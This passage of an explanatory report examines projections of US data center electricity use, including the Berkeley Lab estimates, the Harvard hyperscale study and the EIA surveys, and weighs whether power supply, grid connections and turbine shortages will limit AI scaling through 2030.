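Berkeley Lab's estimate may also still be too low. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reported on a study by the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, that put current US data center use at 256 TWh, or 6% of the national total. If that refers to 2025, as the article suggests, it is about 9% above the 234 TWh in the Reference Case. Spending also keeps rising. The IEA counted more than $400 billion of capital expenditure by the largest technology companies in 2025 and expected a further 75% increase in 2026, most of it after the Update's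 data end. However, IDC's forecasts already assumed strong growth, and some of the added spending may reflect higher chip prices rather than more chips. The possibility of high idle power is a stronger reason to think the estimate is too low, because it would raise electricity use even if IDC's shipment figures are right.

### What have people measured?

Measurements of data centers' actual electricity use would settle much of this, but no one has published them for the whole country. The closest thing to a count of individual sites is a Harvard-led study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) identified 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that serve companies such as Amazon and Google, checked them against satellite images, and estimated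 that they used about 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025.

Guidi and colleagues' estimate is less than half of Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for 2024, but the two figures do not conflict, because the study leaves out smaller data centers, companies' own server rooms and some hyperscale sites. Guidi and colleagues compared their result with IEA figures that imply about 120 TWh for all US hyperscale sites, out of roughly 200 TWh for all data centers. They had captured 56% to 82% of hyperscale electricity use, depending on the scenario.

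The 82 TWh is not a measurement either. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, and the authors assumed that they drew 58% of it on average:

403 × 39.9 MW ≈ 16.1 GW

16.1 GW × 0.58 × 8,760 hours ≈ 82 TWh

Other assumptions, from 48% to 70%, give results from 68 to 99 TWh. The study helps check the number and size of the buildings, but it doesn't establish how heavily the equipment inside them is used, which is also the weakest part of Berkeley Lab's model. Edwards (2026), in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, quoted lead author Gianluca Guidi as saying that electricity use could already be "substantially larger" in 2026.

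EIA is starting to collect official data on data centers' energy use. In March 2026 EIA (2026) began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask 196 companies about at least one data center each. It has not published the results. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency proposed a national survey on November 27 that would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and acknowledges that no existing source comprehensively measures electricity use at data centers. It is unclear from the notice whether companies would have to answer.

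If the survey goes ahead in 2027, it will collect figures for 2026, when the Reference Case implies data centers will use about 300 TWh. The comparison will need care because Berkeley Lab also counts server closets and small rooms below the survey's 1-megawatt threshold.

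## Does the projection show that power will limit AI progress?

People who expect electricity to hold back AI usually reason in four steps:

1. Better AI requires more computation.
2. More computation requires more power.
3. The United States adds power plants and grid connections slowly.
4. Power will therefore cap how far developers can scale up AI.

The 12% figure supports the second step, but the third step needs its own evidence because the figure doesn't show whether the grid can meet the demand. One industry using 12% of US electricity by 2028 sounds like more than the grid could meet because the country's total use barely grew for about two decades.

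Maryam Cope's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that "power is now the significant binding constraint on AI progress." It proposes as a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole computing system.

### How do people use the report in this argument?

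*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025), also from CSIS, cites Berkeley Lab's range as evidence of a surge in demand and calls access to electricity "the binding constraint on expanded computational capacity". Its table of forecasts overstates the surge, giving the growth as 370% to 660%, because it compares average draw in 2023 (20 GW) with interconnection capacity in 2028 (74 to 132 GW). At 50% utilization, the 2023 capacity would be about 40 GW, so Berkeley Lab projects 1.8 to 3.3 times as much capacity in 2028, not 3.7 to 6.6 times.

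Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) cites the same 74 to 132 GW, along with two other forecasts, to argue that the United States needs at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. It warns that by then "infrastructure constraints may start significantly limiting domestic AI operations". It also argues that the country can build fast enough, and asks the government to speed up permits, transmission lines and grid connections. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would benefit from all of these, so it is not a neutral source on how much power AI needs.

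Harvard's Belfer Center makes a narrower claim. It gives the full range of 325 to 580 TWh, then says that in some parts of the country "AI-driven energy demand is outpacing available capacity" and that companies are delaying projects.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with the research group Epoch AI, uses the 2024 report as background but is more optimistic about growth. It concludes that "training compute scaling will likely continue in the near term". But EPRI did not model in detail how many gigawatts training runs could get, so this conclusion is mainly a judgment about money, technology and demand.

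### A demand projection cannot show a shortage

Berkeley Lab's model puts no limit on the power available, so none of these conclusions about supply comes from it. In the 2025 Update, Smith and colleagues explicitly left out major changes in grid power availability because estimating them would require speculation beyond the data.

Using the 12% to predict a power shortage is also awkward, because a shortage would make the 12% less likely. The 580 TWh is electricity that data centers would actually use, so someone would have to supply it. If a lack of power stops companies from switching on their chips, the 2028 total will be lower than the model projects. McGeady and colleagues claim that the largest operators already cannot power all the chips they own. If so, a model that assumes shipped servers are running will overestimate electricity use.

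Treating the projection as the electricity data centers would use if power were available can avoid the contradiction. This reading is reasonable but imperfect, since companies may already order fewer chips when they doubt they can connect them. It also still requires a separate estimate of supply to show whether power will limit AI progress.

On the demand side of that comparison, the Update's Reference Case implies 148 GW of interconnection capacity in 2030, an increase of 17.4 GW a year from 2024. Using NERC's forecast of national electricity use, the Update calculates that data centers would account for 33% of the growth in US electricity use over those six years. All other uses would add 926 TWh, about twice as much as data centers. If NERC's forecast is too high, data centers' share of the growth would be larger, but suppliers would have less total growth to meet.

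The United States adds several dozen gigawatts of generation a year, according to Anthropic. That is more than 17.4 GW, but a gigawatt of solar panels can't reliably supply a gigawatt when demand is highest. McGeady and colleagues adjusted the national fleet's capacity using ratings from PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which counts 13% of solar capacity, 34% of onshore wind and 78% of gas as dependable at peak. By this measure, total capacity has stagnated since 2010, even though the unadjusted figure grew by 172 GW. They acknowledge that applying one region's ratings to the whole country is rough, but the adjusted figure is much better evidence of a shortage than the 12% projection.

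The amount of generation needed also differs from the 17.4 GW. At 50% utilization, the average draw would grow by only 8.7 GW a year, and the contribution to peak demand is probably between the two numbers. Some data centers will also build their own power plants instead of connecting to the grid.

### The grid limits particular places

Annual national electricity use is a poor guide to whether a developer can get power for a large site. In the Update's High Inference Energy scenario, for example, data centers use 782 TWh in 2030 instead of 649, but need the same 148 GW of interconnection capacity because they run the same equipment harder.

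Location matters as much as timing. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, McGeady and colleagues report waits of up to seven years for electricity. Spare generation in another state doesn't help if no transmission line can deliver it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* describes the problem as connecting new data centers rather than a shortage of energy. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* finds capacity bottlenecks in individual regions even when national generation is sufficient.

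Developers can respond to long waits for power, such as the seven-year wait in Virginia, by building where the wait may be shorter, though their choice of sites is limited. McGeady and colleagues found that developers were already looking for places with faster access to power for training data centers, which do not need to be near users. In *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), the nonprofit research organization RAND looked for US locations that could support very large AI sites by 2030. It found moderate potential at most of them, with two sites in Texas and one in Missouri ranking highest.

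### How much of the power would train new models?

The 12% covers everything from email servers to AI clusters, but arguments about scaling often concern the largest training runs. The 2024 report attributed 50% to 53% of AI servers' electricity in 2028 to training. The 2025 Update puts training at about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and roughly 20% in 2030. The difference is partly due to method, because the 2024 report split training from inference by number of servers, while the Update splits them by power, using information from Omdia. Industry experts also told Smith and colleagues that inference was taking up a growing share of AI activity and spending.

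A rough calculation shows what the new share means. AI servers use 55% of the 649 TWh in the Reference Case, or about 357 TWh:

357 TWh × 0.20 ≈ 71 TWh for training

71 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 8 GW of average draw

All AI training in the country would need 18 to 19 GW of interconnection capacity in 2030 if we add overhead at the Update's PUE for AI facilities (about 1.14) and assume 50% capacity utilization. Anthropic expects frontier training alone to need 20 to 25 GW in 2028. Training sites probably use more than 50% of their capacity, which would lower the 2030 estimate and widen the gap. Either Anthropic's projection is too high or the Update's share for training is too low.

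A single training run is a small part of the national total but a very large load in one place. EPRI estimates that the largest runs each drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Anthropic expects them to need 5 GW by 2028. A site drawing 4 GW all year would use 35 TWh, about 5% of the Reference Case total, but few places can deliver that much power to one customer.

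Developers may be able to split a training run across several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple campuses. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, listed under Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, researchers outlined how a 10 GW run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. They expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, though, which suggests that splitting a run still has drawbacks.

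Even if training uses only a small share of the power, progress also depends on inference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perform better when they can use more computation at inference. A company short of power might protect its training runs and ration use of the finished models, but it would then have less revenue to pay for the next run.

### How much computation does the power buy?

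Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so computation can grow faster than power:

growth in computation = growth in power × growth in efficiency

Epoch AI puts the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. In the Update's Reference Case, interconnection capacity grows 22% a year from 2024 to 2030. If data centers keep using the same fraction of that capacity:

1.22 × 1.40 ≈ 1.71

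Computation would grow 71% a year, or about 25-fold over the six years. If a shortage cut the growth in power to 11% a year, computation would grow 55% a year, or about 14-fold by 2030, and would reach the 25-fold level about 15 months late. Even with no growth in power, better chips would provide about 7.5 times as much computation by 2030.

This example is simplified. The 22% covers all data centers, and AI's share of them is growing. Older chips also stay in use for years, and EPRI found a slower efficiency gain of 26% a year in a broader set of chips. But the example shows why a limit on power would slow the growth of computation without setting a fixed ceiling.

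The slowdown could still be severe by the standards of AI developers. EPRI estimates that the computation used to train the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Companies managed this partly by letting training runs last longer, which spreads the same work over more time. EPRI works through an example with fourfold growth in computation, a 26% annual increase in duration and a 40% gain in efficiency:

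4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40) ≈ 2.27

The power needed for a leading training run would more than double every year. Runs now exceed 100 days, and competition makes developers reluctant to wait much longer, so they can't rely as much on lengthening runs. If national power for AI less than doubles each year, the largest runs can keep growing at their current pace only by taking a rising share of it, which could work for several years because they start from a small share.

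The first step of the argument also has a weakness, because AI can improve even when computation grows slowly. EPRI cites research by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that better algorithms let developers get similar results from language models each year with about a third of the computation needed the year before. Developers have so far used such savings to train better models rather than to save electricity, so this doesn't imply that demand for power will fall.

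### Is power already slowing data centers?

There is good evidence of delays, mostly in getting equipment and connecting to the grid. McGeady and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the main gas turbine manufacturers had orders extending past 2028, so a project that ordered a turbine at that time was unlikely to run before 2030. Anthropic lists typical waits of four to six years to connect a new power plant to the grid, and lead times of about three years for US-made transformers and circuit breakers.

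These problems persisted in mid-2026. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) identifies 17 barriers, from an initial 66, that the federal government could help address by 2030, including slow permits and manual connection studies. RAND estimates that reforms could free up 92 to 297 GW, with the largest gains from better use of grid connections. The high figure includes up to 106 GW from measures such as using data centers' backup generators in emergencies. Supply could be tight at the low end of this range and comfortable at the high end, and the gains depend on policymakers acting quickly.

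Local opposition is another obstacle. Some places have imposed moratoria on new data centers, and the newsletter Faster, Please! links to a Heatmap story about lawsuits challenging such bans as unconstitutional. Money alone may not overcome a ban, even for a company that can pay more for turbines.

The most detailed reply to these concerns is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). Epoch AI assumes that US AI data centers will need 100 GW by 2030, more than its own range of 30 to 80 GW, and argues that several sources together could supply it. The argument relies heavily on companies' willingness to pay more for power. In leading data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so tripling the cost of power would raise the combined bill by roughly 18%. A company that has already bought the chips would lose far more by leaving them idle than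 by paying the higher price for power.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acted on this logic in Memphis. Facing a long wait for grid power, it rented portable gas generators that cost much more to run than an ordinary gas plant. McGeady and colleagues tell this story as evidence of how scarce power is, and Epoch AI tells it as evidence that companies can get around the scarcity. Both are right.

Only part of the gas turbine capacity that Epoch AI counts is likely to go to US buyers. Epoch AI adds up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens to get more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, but US customers provided only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If US buyers took 20% to 40% of 200 GW, they would get 40 to 80 GW. Epoch AI treats 80% of gas capacity as dependable, which would leave about 32 to 64 GW. AI companies would then have to outbid other US buyers for most of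 it. Smaller turbines based on jet engines often cost more than large plants, but they can be ready in 18 to 24 months instead of 36 to 48.

Solar has a similar problem. Epoch AI counts 200 GW of new panels over five years as 40 GW for data centers. At PJM's 13% rating for solar, they would count as 26 GW. Batteries could raise that figure. Epoch AI thinks off-grid solar sites could add much more, but it calls that approach speculative.

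Flexible demand may be the largest source of additional capacity. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so it has spare capacity most of the time. One study that Epoch AI cites found that the grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual electricity use by just 0.25%, with partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee. But nobody has tried this at close to that scale, and technology companies objected when PJM proposed a version that could become mandatory.

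Companies can also build data centers abroad, and RAND (2025) warned that this would become more appealing if US firms could not get reliable and affordable power. The 12% covers only US data centers, so even a proven US shortage would not show that AI development worldwide had to slow. Anthropic and McGeady and colleagues would still see a move abroad as part of the problem, because they want the computing capacity to be in the United States.

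Epoch AI concludes that power will add "months — but not years" to construction times. The evidence since then mostly fits this. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In October, it found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Neither figure shows how much faster growth would have been with plentiful power, and companies can buy chips before they can plug them in. But no hard national limit had stopped the largest projects by late 2026. The next few years will test that conclusion more. As of April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 GW operating in Abilene, Texas, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

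### Who pays for new power?

The projection supports calls to build power plants and lines faster, but also calls to protect customers from the cost of overbuilding, and these can conflict. Data centers may need between 74 and 132 GW of capacity by 2028. If utilities build for the high end and demand comes in at the low end, households and small businesses could pay for equipment that nobody needs.

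Electricity bills are already a political issue. Fortune (2025) reported that data centers had raised a typical Ohio household's bill by at least $15 a month that summer. Anthropic calls for faster construction but also wants policymakers to keep prices low for ratepayers. In *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, the America First Policy Institute also favors building quickly but insists that large new customers "should pay their own way", including for the grid infrastructure that serves them. AI companies can probably afford to do so if power costs a tenth as much as their chips. Paying their own way would also give them a reason to request only the capacity they expect to use.
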